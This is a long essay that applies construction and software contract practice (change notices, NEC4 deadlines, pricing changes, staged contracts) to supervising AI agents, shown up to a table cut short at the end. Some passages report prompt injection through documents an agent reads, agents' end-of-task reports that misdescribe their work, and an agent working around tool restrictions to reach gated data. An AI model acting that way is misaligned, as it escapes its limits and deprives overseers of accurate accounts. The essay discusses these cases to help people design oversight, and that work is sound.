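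Text that the agent merely reads should carry no authority. An old invoice might contain the words "send all future bills to this address", and the agent should copy them like any other record. Attackers exploit agents that follow such text by hiding instructions in documents, a technique called prompt injection. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that written warnings to the model can't reliably prevent prompt injection once the agent has powerful tools, and that separate software should check each action against the authority the agent holds at that moment.

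Ibrahim and Li treat delegation to an AI agent as a contract with conditions, such as an expiry time. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second can receive only part of the first one's authority. So if the invoice agent can't alter the old database, neither can any agent it delegates to. They support the design with mathematical proofs and with speed tests on large artificial sets of permissions. But a permission system controls access to resources and is less suited to judging whether the client wanted a particular use of them. An agent that may edit the invoice code can add a currency field without exceeding its permissions, even if the addition is a change from the brief.

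The rules on who may order a change should also cover reports from other agents. Apodex's design treats these reports as tool results and counts only messages from the user as user input. If a helper agent recommends adding a second currency, its recommendation is information for the main agent to consider, with no more authority than a failed test.

Instruction files are harder to classify because they contain real orders and several people may be able to edit them. An edit should have only the authority of whoever made it. If the colleague in accounts deletes "no extra currencies" from the file, the agent still needs the client's approval to add currencies. It also needs that approval if it deletes the line itself.

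## Giving notice of changes that nobody ordered

The three-level rule assumes that the client knowingly asks for something new, but a task can also grow through a constructive change, such as the passing remark to the electrician about the cables. Under most contracts, the contractor is expected to point out such a change, since they are often the first to see that the work has grown.

### Notice under the federal clause

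Paragraph (b) of the federal construction clause, *52.243-4 Changes*, covers constructive changes, a term used in commentaries such as SamSearch's *FAR 52.243-4—Changes* but not in the clause itself. Besides formal change orders, the clause treats any written or spoken order from the contracting officer that causes a change as a change order, provided the contractor gives written notice. An "order" can be an interpretation. For example, if the specification calls for weatherproof paint and the officer insists that this means three coats, a contractor who reasonably priced two may have a claim.

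The notice must give the date, circumstances and source of the order, and state that the contractor regards it as a change order. Without that statement, the officer could honestly believe they had only explained the contract.

Paragraph (d) bars the contractor from claiming costs incurred more than 20 days before the notice. Suppose the third coat adds $100 a day and the contractor gives notice at the end of day 50. The contractor loses the first $3,000 but can still claim the $2,000 from the last 20 days and any later costs.

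The 20-day limit doesn't apply when the government is responsible for a defective specification, and the adjustment includes whatever the contractor reasonably spent trying to comply with it. A crew may need weeks of failed attempts to learn that the specification is at fault, so it could hardly have given notice earlier.

Under paragraph (e), the contractor has 30 days from the notice to state the general nature and amount of the claim, or can include both in the notice. Agencies may vary the period. *Part 843—Contract Modifications* (2019) lets Department of Veterans Affairs officers extend it to at most 60 days.

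Paragraph (b) applies only to orders from the contracting officer, so it doesn't cover an inspector's request for a third coat. A broader related clause requires the contractor to give prompt written notice whenever it believes the government's conduct has changed the contract, according to SamSearch's *FAR 52.243-7—Notification of Changes*. The contractor keeps working in the meantime, and the government has to respond in writing.

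### The NEC4 timetable

Under NEC4, a family of standard contracts widely used in British civil engineering, a project manager acts for the client and almost every step has a deadline. According to NEC's *Compensation events*, the main contract lists 21 kinds of "compensation event", including late access to the site and unexpected ground conditions, that may entitle the contractor to more money or time.

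Suppose a contractor laying a drain finds old bricks in a trial pit. There may be a buried foundation ahead, so the contractor sends an early warning while the project manager can still move the drain. In *NEC101*, Campbell and Gerrard (2024) advise using early warnings for what could happen and notifying a compensation event only once it has happened. If the digger hits the foundation, deadlines begin to apply. CECA describes these in *Lack of response, time-bars and deemed acceptances in NEC contracts* (2025), a briefing for civil engineering contractors.

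| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the event | Contractor | Eight weeks from becoming aware of it | The contractor loses the claim |
| Decision on whether the event qualifies | Project manager | One week | After a reminder and two more weeks, it qualifies |
| Quotation for money and time | Contractor | Three weeks | The project manager sets the figures |
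| Reply to the quotation | Project manager | Two weeks | After a reminder and two more weeks, the quotation binds the client |

The first deadline makes the contractor decide whether to claim while the crew still remembers what it found. The project manager then has to decide whether the claim is valid in principle before seeing a price. The contractor has reason to quote on time, because the project manager's own figures are unlikely to be higher or better informed. The project manager then has to read the quotation and accept or contest it, since continued silence would commit the client to the whole quotation.

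The reminder protects a project manager who has overlooked a message. The contractor doesn't have to send one, but silence counts as acceptance only if it does. If the contractor uses all the time allowed, sends each reminder immediately and never gets an answer, it has a binding price 18 weeks after finding the foundation. NEC's version for small jobs is stricter on both sides. The contractor has four weeks to give notice, and an unanswered quotation takes effect without a reminder.

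### Good claims lost to a deadline

A contractor who misses the eight-week deadline gets nothing, in NEC's words, "even if it makes a compelling case". NEC defends this as a way to stop claims from piling up during the project. The objection is that the penalty bears no relation to the harm, since a contractor who gives notice one day late may lose the whole claim even if the client knew about the problem all along.

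In *Education 4 Ayrshire v South Ayrshire Council* (2009), a case included in Fenwick Elliott's *Compensation events under NEC3*, a contractor working on six new schools found asbestos. It wrote to the council about the delay but didn't follow the contract's procedure for claiming. The Scottish judge thought courts should be slow to rescue a party that ignores clear terms, and disallowed the claim.

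Other courts have been more lenient. In *City Inn v Shepherd Construction* (2010), a client had discussed a claim in detail without mentioning the missing paperwork, and the court held that the client had given up the right to object on that ground. In a Northern Irish case from 2014, a housing authority told its asbestos consultants at a meeting to take many more samples than the contract required. The consultants gave notice more than eight weeks later, but the court held that the time bar didn't apply because the authority should have given the notice itself.

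NEC4's time bar similarly exempts events that arise from the project manager's instructions. CECA calculates that the contractor must still give notice of roughly two thirds of the listed kinds of event. But Campbell and Gerrard estimate that about 90% of actual events come from the project manager's instructions, so the time bar applies to only about a tenth of them. That tenth includes unexpected ground conditions, which can be very expensive.

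The federal 20-day rule seems better than NEC4's eight-week limit. Under the federal rule, a contractor who is already late still gains by reporting today, because each further day of delay loses them another day's money. An NEC4 contractor has no such reason to report once the eight weeks have passed.

Neither rule would make an AI agent report anything, because an agent has no claim to lose. A client who refused to consider an agent's late reports would only lose information. But the client can still borrow two things from these contracts: the list of events that require a notice and the facts that the notice must contain.

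### What an AI agent should report

Three events should trigger a notice from an AI agent.

1. An assumption in the brief proves false, or the next step depends on an assumption that the agent cannot confirm.
2. Two instructions conflict, or a casual remark from the client would alter the work if the agent acted on it.
3. The agent forecasts that the task will cost more than the cap. It should report this when the forecast changes, while there is still money to spend differently.

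The agent can give early warning of lesser worries in its regular progress report. A client who gets a separate message about each one will probably start to skim. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention.

In the invoice example, suppose the agent is waiting for a new brief that covers the second currency. While reading the old records to prepare, it finds 300 invoices with no recorded currency. This didn't matter while every invoice was in the same currency. But some of the 300 went to customers abroad, and once the service handles two currencies, a blank could mean either currency. The client never ordered work on old invoices, but somebody now has to decide what to do with these. The agent's notice could read as follows.

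- **What and when.** Found at 23:40 on Friday: 300 old invoices with no recorded currency, some of them to customers abroad.
- **Source.** The client's request for a second currency, sent earlier on Friday.
- **Effect on the brief.** This is a change. The assumption that all invoices are in one currency may be false, and a blank no longer has a clear meaning.
- **Work affected.** 180 of the 300 are already in the new database, with the currency still blank.
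- **Cost.** $250 spent so far. Checking the 300 against payment records would add about $30 and needs access to those records.
- **Decision needed.** Which currency applies, or who would know?
- **Meanwhile.** Moving customers' addresses. The 300 invoices stay blank until the client decides.

The first three items follow paragraph (b) of the federal clause, and the cost follows paragraph (e). The list of work already affected is an addition. A contractor would put such a list in a claim for money, but an AI agent's client needs it to know what might have to be redone.

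A summary at the end of the task is a poor substitute for such a notice. Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' closing reports mentioned about one action in eleven, according to Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026). That ratio alone is not alarming, since nobody needs a list of every file an agent opened. But the reports drifted back towards the original plan most strongly in sessions where the agent had abandoned it, which is more worrying. However, the researchers' own validation check failed, and they do not go as far as calling the reports false.

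### How often agents stop to ask

In the February study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%) and getting approval (11%). Among 500,000 interruptions by people, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and only 5% changed the requirements. Even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns, so interruptions that change the requirements occur in well under 1% of turns. That figure excludes changes that users saved for their next message. Some "corrections" may also have been constructive changes, since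 an instruction like "use the other date format" can be either.

Anthropic had a model sort the reasons, and warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tested whether agents ask the right questions. It put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing a fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied the missing fact only if a question was about one of the gaps.

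With full information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When some of that information was missing and they had to ask for it, they solved 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. These drops are larger than they would be in ordinary work, because the benchmark includes only tasks that were almost impossible to complete without asking. The more telling result is that no model asked about more than 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, or 36% in the programming tasks.

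Asking about everything would be no solution. The benchmark scores an agent's questions by

score = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of its questions that concern a real gap and R is the share of gaps it asks about. An agent that uses 50 questions to fill four gaps out of five has R = 80% but P = 8%, and scores only 14.5%. The best result was 57.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks.

Trinh and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 the written database tasks without letting it look at the databases. It asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. A long round of questions before work starts would therefore miss most of what an agent needs to ask, which is a good reason for agents to give notice during the task.

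Those models are now out of date, but newer results suggest the same thing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with facts missing. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not. They seem to have trouble telling which missing facts matter.

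An agent may also notice an obstacle and carry on. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described things Claude should not have done, such as using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages, and reaching data behind a fee or an access token. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. Anthropic's report collects known incidents, with minimal real-world impact, so it doesn't show how often agents do this. But it does show that a client can't count on an agent to follow "stop and ask" in a brief. An agent with the same habit might label all 300 invoices with the client's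 usual currency and finish the job.

At every milestone, the client can ask the agent to mark each assumption as confirmed, false or not yet checked, which makes it harder for the agent to leave one unmentioned. In Schmalbach's pilot, agents usually supplied the sections their instructions asked for. An agent can still write "confirmed" without checking, so it should name the records it looked at.

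### When the client does not answer

Clients often fail to answer because they have too much to read. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of its own staff. Interactive sessions were waiting for a person about 80% of the time, and reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week. At OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that over 10% of users of its Codex agent manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. If a notice goes unanswered in these conditions, probably nobody has read it.

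Even a clear "yes" can be weak evidence of consent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports a test of 1,053 paid developers working with a coding agent. One of the agent's requests for approval was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic published the result in support of a feature that replaces most such requests, but the refusal rate is low enough to matter anyway.

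Under NEC4, an unanswered quotation can be deemed accepted, which binds the client to the price of an event that has already happened or a change that the project manager has already ordered. But if the project manager asks for a quotation for a change that is only under consideration and then doesn't reply, the change does not go ahead. A contractor also may not build from a design until the project manager accepts it, however long that takes, although CECA notes that the contractor can claim for the delay. An AI agent that proposes a change is in the same position as the contractor with the unaccepted design, so silence should not let it proceed.

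The client can make one exception by stating in the brief what the agent should do if no answer comes. This is advance permission with a waiting period, and it suits choices that stay under the cap and that the client can easily undo. It should never cover a new permission, a higher cap or the removal of an exclusion. The waiting period should run only during the client's working hours and include a reminder. Otherwise an agent could send 30 proposals overnight, wait ten minutes on each, and deliver a different program by morning.

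The software should keep track of the deadline, since an agent may misjudge when a working day has ended. In construction, CECA reports that many online systems for managing NEC contracts do not register a deemed acceptance, so a contractor may be unable to submit a quotation until somebody with special access corrects the record.

An idle agent costs the client almost nothing, but waiting delays the work, and for an urgent job that may be worse than a wrong guess. In the invoice example, the brief gives the client one working day to answer, so the answer to a notice sent late on Friday is due by the end of Monday. If none has come by Tuesday, the agent sends a reminder and leaves the 300 currencies blank, since blanks are easy to find and fill in later. The client's usual currency would probably be right for most of them, but any wrong labels would look just like the correct ones.

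## Pricing a change and the cost of renegotiating

Once the client has answered a notice and still wants the change, somebody has to work out what it will cost. The cost depends partly on how the client is paying for the rest of the job, because forms of payment differ in who bears unexpected costs.

### Who pays for a surprise

Under a fixed price, the client pays a sum agreed before work starts, whatever the work costs. Under cost-plus, the client reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Under time and materials, the client pays for materials and for each hour of labour, at a rate that includes the contractor's profit. Clients often add a ceiling, and in US federal contracts the contractor may stop work on reaching it. A guaranteed maximum price also limits the bill, but the contractor must finish the job even after reaching it. Software and consulting firms use most of these forms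 too.

Suppose a job that everyone expected to cost $10,000 in labour and materials costs $13,000, although the client has asked for nothing new.

| Form of payment | What the client pays | What happens to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $11,000 | $11,000 | Finishes and loses $2,000 |
| Cost-plus with a $1,000 fee | $14,000 | Finishes and earns $1,000 |
| Time and materials with a $12,000 ceiling | $12,000 | May stop with the job unfinished |
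| Guaranteed maximum of $12,000 | $12,000 | Finishes and loses $1,000 |

The $600 cap in the invoice brief works like the ceiling on a time-and-materials contract. It protects the client from a larger bill, but the client could still spend $600 and have a service that is only half moved. A guaranteed maximum would be safer for the client, if one were available. In *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, Makovšek and Bridge (2021) consider guaranteed maximums unsuitable for projects with many serious risks that nobody can price openly.

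Under a target-price contract, the client pays the actual costs, and the two sides then split any saving or overrun in agreed proportions. Makovšek and Bridge quote the Roman engineer Vitruvius on a much older way of sharing overruns, from Greece, in which a builder pledged property against an estimate. The treasury paid for an overrun of up to a quarter of the estimate, and anything beyond that came out of the builder's property, so on a $400 estimate the client would have paid at most $500.

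Road builders mostly work for unit prices, such as $25 for each ton of asphalt they lay. The client pays more if the job needs more asphalt than expected, while the contractor absorbs the extra cost if a ton is more expensive to lay. Economists often count unit-price contracts as a kind of cost-plus contract, although a contractor who lays asphalt cheaply keeps the saving.

Contractors charge for bearing risk, sometimes heavily. Makovšek and Bridge report that Oklahoma began compensating road contractors for large rises in the price of oil, an ingredient of asphalt. The payments added about 5% to the cost of the items they covered, but winning bids for those items fell by 11.7%. The state had evidently been paying contractors more to bear the risk of oil price rises than it cost the state to bear that risk itself.

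### Putting a price on the change itself

A fixed price covers only the work in the plans, so a contractor is entitled to more money if the client adds to them. When a change directive affects the price, the AIA's general conditions allow four ways to calculate the adjustment.

1. Both sides accept a lump sum, with a breakdown and enough data to check it.
2. They use unit prices from the contract, or agree on some now.
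3. The client pays the cost, calculated in an agreed way, plus a fixed or percentage fee.
4. The architect sets the figure from the reasonable expenditures and savings that the change causes, with an allowance for overhead and profit.

The architect steps in if the contractor doesn't answer promptly or disputes the method. The contractor then has to keep itemised accounts of the change. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, note that a directive adds paperwork and is likely to spoil the working relationship.

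Unit prices are the quickest way to price a change, but they can miss the adaptation cost. If the couple with the garage had agreed on $1,700 per window, that price would have covered the second window and its fitting, but not the $700 for tearing out plasterboard and rebooking the electrician.

An equitable adjustment is meant to leave the contractor's profit or loss where it was before the change. For a fixed-price job, the calculation is

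new price = old price − C₀ + C₁ + m

where C₀ is what the work would have cost without the change, C₁ is what it costs with the change, and m is overhead and profit on the difference. Suppose the builder priced the garage floor at $3,000 by mistake, when it was going to cost $4,000. The couple then asks for a thicker floor that costs $5,500. The new price is $4,500 plus m, and the builder still loses $1,000 on the original mistake. If the builder could simply charge $5,500 for the new floor, any change would be a chance to escape from a bad bid.

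The problem with the formula is that C₀ is the cost of a floor nobody will now build, so neither the builder nor the couple can prove what it would have been. The builder has a reason to claim a low figure, and the couple has a reason to claim a high one.

### When haggling costs more than fixed prices save

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, built a model of this problem. The client chooses how completely to specify the work and whether to pay a fixed price or cost-plus. In the simplified version that Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis published two years later, τ is the probability that the plans cover everything that happens. If they do, the finished project is worth v to the client. If they don't, the parties have to adapt the project and it is worth less. The client's expected gain is

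τv + (1 − τ)v_y − c_y − d(τ, T)

where y is F for a fixed price or C for cost-plus, v_y is the value of a project that needed adapting, c_y is the cost of building it, and d is the cost of drawing up plans. Plans cost more if they are more complete, and also if the project is more complex, which is what T measures.

One assumption in the model is that the work costs less under a fixed price (c_F) than under cost-plus (c_C), because a contractor on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves. Another is that a change yields less value under a fixed price (v_F) than under cost-plus (v_C). Under cost-plus, the contractor makes the change and bills for it. Under a fixed price, the two sides need a new deal, and the contractor knows its own costs better than the client does. Because the client can't easily tell a fair quote from a padded one, the two sides waste time bargaining and may give up on a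 change that was worth making.

For a given set of plans, cost-plus is the better choice when

(1 − τ)(v_C − v_F) > c_C − c_F

If a fixed price would save $3,000 in building costs but haggling over a change would waste $10,000, the client should choose the fixed price as long as the chance of a change is below 30%. Completing the plans costs more on a complex project, so the client leaves more gaps, which makes a change more likely. Clients therefore pair detailed plans with fixed prices and loose plans with cost-plus contracts.

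Data on private buildings in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 fit this reasonably well. Bajari and colleagues found that clients were more likely to negotiate contracts for complex projects, and negotiated contracts are usually cost-plus. Clients negotiated 44% of the private non-residential contracts and put 18% out to open bidding, whereas public agencies used competitive bidding for 97% of theirs. However, negotiation also lets a contractor help with the design, which is useful on a complex project whatever the form of payment, so the pattern doesn't show that clients were trying to avoid haggling.

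The theory fits large public works less well. Makovšek and Bridge find that negotiating a contract, or hiring one firm to both design and build, doesn't clearly reduce later renegotiation. They think economists have paid too little attention to what bidders don't know when they name a price. An uncertain bidder adds a margin for everything that might go wrong, so a fixed price can be expensive even if nothing changes.

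### What changes cost on highways

*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that adaptation costs on highway paving contracts were 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, much more than the contractors' profit markups. According to Makovšek and Bridge, the sample contained 3,661 bids for projects that averaged about $2 million.

Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2006) report in an early draft that one of them had seen such costs as a student working on a road crew. The crew was laying hot asphalt over old concrete whose cracks were full of latex sealer, and the heated sealer kept bursting through the fresh surface. Labourers had to dig it out of thousands of cracks, mostly with hand tools, while trucks of asphalt often waited in line for an hour. The contractor wanted machines, but the state wanted hand labour because machines left some sealer behind. They also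 argued at length over who should pay.

Nobody records adaptation costs directly, so Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis inferred them from bids, using a method set out in a later draft (2007) with data from California. The state's records include each bidder's unit prices, the state's cost estimate, and the final quantities and extra payments. The method assumes that experienced contractors can roughly foresee the changes when they read the plans. If a contractor expects a change to bring in a dollar of pure profit, competition should push its bid down by a dollar. If contractors bid more on jobs with more changes, the changes must be costing them more than they bring in.

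The researchers found the second pattern. According to one later account, the published study estimates $2.20 in adaptation costs for every dollar of additional work when quantities increased. A contractor who expects to collect an extra dollar and spend $2.20 has to bid $1.20 more to break even.

Jobs with many changes may be harder, in which case bidders would have charged more for them anyway. The analysis controlled for the state's cost estimate, each firm's usual prices and its distance from the site. As a further check, the 2007 draft used the identity of the state engineer on each project, since some engineers approve extra payments more readily than others. The estimates stayed large. The check would fail, however, if the state tended to give its difficult roads to particular engineers.

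*Renegotiation of Highway Construction Contracts* (Sicotte, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2013) examined 312 Vermont projects from 2004 to 2009, mostly roads and bridges. Over 80% had change orders, which raised the cost of those projects by 8% on average. If the other 56 projects cost exactly what the contractors bid, the average increase across all 312 was about 6.5%. Many of the change orders were automatic corrections for fuel or asphalt prices, which involved no new work and no negotiation.

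Vermont's 8% is the whole increase in price, including the extra asphalt and steel the state received, while California's 7.5% to 14% covers only the costs on top of the work itself.

Vermont's contracts also cast some doubt on the California result. Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2016) found in *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation* that contractors' costs did not rise disproportionately on projects with renegotiation. They accept that adaptation costs may exist, but if so, they were too small to detect within the cost of a whole project.

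De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2015) estimate that changes in Texas raised bidders' costs by 4% to 6% until the state sharply cut its spending on change orders in the mid-2000s, and by closer to 1% afterwards. This suggests that a client can avoid much of the cost, although other things may also have changed in Texas then. Estimates range from no detectable effect to 14%, so applying any of these percentages to another industry would be unwise.

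### Bidding low and charging for changes

Because of the hold-up problem, competition does little to keep down the price of a change. Oregon's transportation department, ODOT (2020), noted in an audit that its change orders are not directly subject to competitive bidding. Its engineers used various methods to estimate or justify the prices.

A contractor who expects this can plan for it. In an example from the California researchers, the state estimates that a road will need 50 rumble strips, 10,000 square yards of sidewalk and 25,000 tons of asphalt. The contractor reads the plans and concludes the job will take 30,000 tons of asphalt and only 7,000 square yards of sidewalk.

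| | Ordinary bid | Unbalanced bid |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, per ton | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk, per square yard | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips, each | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total on the state's quantities | $715,250 | $715,250 |
| Payment on the real quantities | $813,250 | $833,250 |

Both bids have the same chance of winning, but the unbalanced one pays the contractor $20,000 more. The contractor has spotted an error in the plans and kept quiet about it, but hasn't lied about anything.

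Contractors in Vermont seem to bid more on items they expect to renegotiate. Sicotte and colleagues found that bids were 7.5% higher on the most frequently renegotiated items than on items without change orders. Jung and colleagues estimate that strategic bidding raised profit margins by 7% to 9% on renegotiated items and by 3% to 4% on whole projects. Contractors bid less on the other items, which kept their total bids competitive.

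The effect in California was much weaker. In the 2007 draft, an item that ran 10% over its estimated quantity had a unit price only about 0.25% higher. The state can reject a badly unbalanced bid, and it can renegotiate the unit price of an item that overruns by more than 25%. Those rules probably discourage the more blatant unbalanced bids.

### Who pays when an AI agent redoes its work

A vendor that charges by the token bills the client for everything the AI agent reads and writes, including failed attempts and repairs to its own mistakes. A builder on a fixed price, by contrast, repairs mistakes without charge. A spending cap limits the total bill, but the client still pays for the agent's mistakes up to the cap.

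The vendor also earns a margin on each token, so it makes more money when the agent works less efficiently. eCampusOntario's *Construction Pricing and Contracting* lists a close equivalent for builders, the cost-plus contract with a fixed percentage fee. US federal agencies are not allowed to use it, because the contractor's profit grows with every dollar it spends. Vendors still have a reason to keep their agents efficient, since customers can compare bills and leave. That pressure is stronger on a routine task than on a job the client will buy only once.

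Charges per action are harder to predict. The software around an agent may save its progress, retry a failed call or resume the task after a crash, and each of these can count as a billable action. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an outage could raise the customer's bill. This is an opinion piece without billing data, but the complaint is reasonable. A state that pays by the ton has an engineer's estimate of how many tons the road needs, whereas the agent's client knows the price per action but has little idea how many actions the task will take. The article argues for charging for each complete run, with long runs costing more. The client would then want to know whether changing the task midway starts a second run.

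According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, OpenAI has given some major customers the option of paying only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support interaction. Salesforce and others are trying similar pricing. Under this pricing, the vendor pays for retries and for mistakes it corrects before completion.

Bajari and Tadelis's model may explain why fixed prices came early to support. A support conversation is short and much like thousands of others, and its requirements seldom change, so a fixed price suits it. A fixed price suits the invoice move less well. If the client asks for a second currency after the agent has used $250 of computing, the vendor has to absorb the cost of the extra work or ask for more money. A careful vendor would put a clause about changes in the contract, but the parties would still have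 to haggle over the change. Under usage pricing, the client can change the task without a new deal, but the vendor has less reason to keep costs down.

A vendor would find it difficult to profit from changes as a low bidder does, because the price per token is public. Adding the second currency costs the same per token as the original move, so the vendor has no special price to inflate. A client who holds the code and the data can also bring in another vendor's agent, although the client would have to pay for that agent to read its way into the project.

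Pricing per result gives vendors more room to bid low and charge more for changes. Suppose one vendor offers to move the invoice service for $400 and charges $150 for each later addition, while another asks for $450 and $60. The first is $50 cheaper if nothing changes, but $40 more expensive after one addition and $130 more expensive after two. A vendor that has handled hundreds of such moves knows how often clients add something, and a client doing it once probably doesn't. Vendors may use that knowledge when setting prices, though this is a conjecture based on how road builders behave. The client can easily guard against it by asking beforehand for the price of likely additions and comparing the totals with one or two included.

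### The price of a second currency

In the invoice example, the vendor charges by usage and the original estimate is still $400. Once the client agrees to let the agent look at the payment records, the agent can price the change.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| New work: currency field, invoices in both currencies and tests ($60); checking the 300 old invoices ($30) | $90 |
| Rework: adding currencies to invoices already copied and repeating the checks on them | $40 |
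| Dropped work: single-currency tests that no longer apply | −$20 |
| **Net cost of the change** | **$110** |

The new forecast is $510, which is $90 under the cap of $600. The agent has spent $250 and expects to spend another $260, so the remaining work could cost about a third more than forecast before reaching the cap. That is a fairly thin margin for work on old records that nobody has examined yet, so the client might raise the cap now or tell the agent what to leave out if money runs short.

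The $40 of rework is adaptation cost, and the client would have avoided most of it by asking for two currencies at the start. The $20 credit corresponds to the savings an architect would deduct under A201. It is the least reliable number in the table because it estimates the cost of tests that nobody will run.

The agent should keep any overrun on the original task out of the price of the change. If the move was already heading for $430 before the client mentioned currencies, the honest forecast would be $540, which is the $400 estimate plus a $30 overrun and $110 for the change. An agent that reported "$140 for the second currency" would be hiding the overrun in the client's request, much as a builder might overcharge for a thicker floor to recover from a bad bid. An agent has no money to gain from this, but it could easily do it by accident if it only compares the new total with the old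 estimate. The brief can prevent the mistake by requiring two new forecasts, one with the change and one without.

### When a quote is not worth having

Arguing over a sum can cost more than the sum is worth. California deducts money from a contractor's payment when work is late or doesn't meet the specifications. In the 2007 draft, each dollar of deductions came with $6.36 of adaptation costs, which contractors had already built into their bids. The median deduction was $6,118, so collecting it cost the state almost $40,000. The $6.36 estimate is probably too high, since projects with deductions tend to have gone wrong in other ways. But even if the true figure were a quarter as large, the state would lose money on the typical deduction, although the threat of one may keep other contractors on time.

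An AI agent has no reason to hold out for a better price, so its client avoids most of the haggling. But the client still has to read the quote. Asking for one makes sense when

p × s > k

where p is the chance that the quote changes the client's mind, s is what the client then saves, and k is the cost of producing and reading the quote.

Suppose the client's time is worth $60 an hour. The client asks for a list of unpaid invoices in the final report, which would cost $5 in agent work. Preparing a quote costs $2 and reading it takes the client ten minutes, or $10, so k is $12. The quote would not be worth having even if the client were certain to cancel the list after seeing the quote, because cancelling would save only $5.

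Suppose the quote and new brief for the second currency take $5 of the agent's work and half an hour of the client's time, worth $30, for a total of $35. If the client could save only the $110, the procedure would be worth its cost only if the chance of the client dropping the idea were at least 32%. Most clients who need to bill in two currencies will not drop the idea over $110, so stopping for a quote is hard to justify purely as a way to control spending.

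The better reason for the procedure is that it may prevent a mistake with the 300 old invoices. If guessing their currency wrong would cost $1,000 in corrections and apologies, a 4% chance of preventing that is enough to cover the procedure's cost. So an agent that sends the client only the $110 price leaves out the questions that should come with it, which are worth more than the price.

Road agencies use thresholds to avoid pricing every small change. California normally pays the agreed unit price for small differences in quantity, and Vermont records a change order when the cost of an item rises by at least 5% or the total payment goes up. An invoice client could let the agent make any permitted addition under $20 without a quote. The brief would also need a limit on the running total of these additions, say $60, because ten additions at $19 each would otherwise use up $190 of the $200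 between the estimate and the cap.

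## Software and consulting contracts that buy work in stages

Thresholds for small changes save some paperwork, but they don't help a client who expects to rethink half of the work. For such clients, software firms and consultants often leave most of the detail out of the contract. The client commits to one stage at a time and decides what the next should contain after seeing the results.

### Four ways to decide later

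One way to buy work in stages is to pay first for a discovery phase, a short study of the problem before anyone prices a solution. A consultant might charge $15,000 to spend three weeks finding out why a warehouse ships its orders late. The client can then hire the same consultant to fix the problem, hire somebody else, or do nothing. The US government guide *agile acquisition* divides software projects into discovery, development and continuous improvement, and tells agencies to fund each phase when it begins.

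Another way is to issue short work orders under a master agreement. The US Navy's F/A-18 fighter programme could issue an order within a week and had more than 200 small requirements in progress at any time, according to George Mason University's *Agile Work Statements*, part of a playbook for defence buyers. The programme office had nearly 700 technical staff of its own to manage these requirements, a number few clients could match.

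A client can also hire a fixed team for a fixed period. The contract might require six full-time developers, an example from MITRE's *Technology Maturity and Risk Reduction (TMRR) Phase*, and leave the software's functions to a separate list. The client then knows the price and finishing date from the start, but not how much software it will get.

That list, the product backlog, ranks everything the client wants. The U.S. Digital Service's *TechFAR Handbook for Procuring Digital Services Using Agile Processes* (2014) describes a team working through it in "sprints" of one to four weeks. The team picks items for each sprint and should have working code for them by the end. In George Mason's model work statement, the developers estimate each item's effort, the client estimates its value, and the two agree on acceptance tests when they plan the sprint. The client may reorder the list between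 sprints but should not change the current sprint.

The contract contains the price, the period, the testing and security procedures, the data rights and a "product vision", which is a short statement of what the software is for. The ranked list stays outside the contract, so the client can reorder it without a change order.

The product vision limits what the client may add to the list. Under the U.S. Digital Service's *Modifying Agile Contracts*, new work is within scope if it serves the vision or one of the high-level goals in the requirements document. The legal test is whether firms bidding for the original contract could reasonably have expected such a change. This test protects firms that might have bid for the extra work, while the rule on cardinal changes mostly protects the contractor. Almost any database feature would serve one of the sample goals, which is to give a group of users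 more timely, accurate and complete data. That is probably why the guidance also recommends performance standards to guard against useless features and an exhausted budget.

A vision this broad would be too loose as the only limit on an AI agent, since "improve invoicing" would cover a second currency. The list is a better limit if the brief restricts the agent to items the client has put in the current stage.

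### Swapping one requirement for another

With a fixed team, the client can add a new requirement by dropping an old one. George Mason's model work statement doesn't require the two to be equal in size, but the effort estimates make them easy to compare.

Suppose a clinic hires four developers at $800 a day each to build a booking website. A sprint of ten working days costs $32,000 and provides 40 developer-days. The clinic has planned the next sprint as follows.

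| Item | Effort in developer-days |
|---|---|
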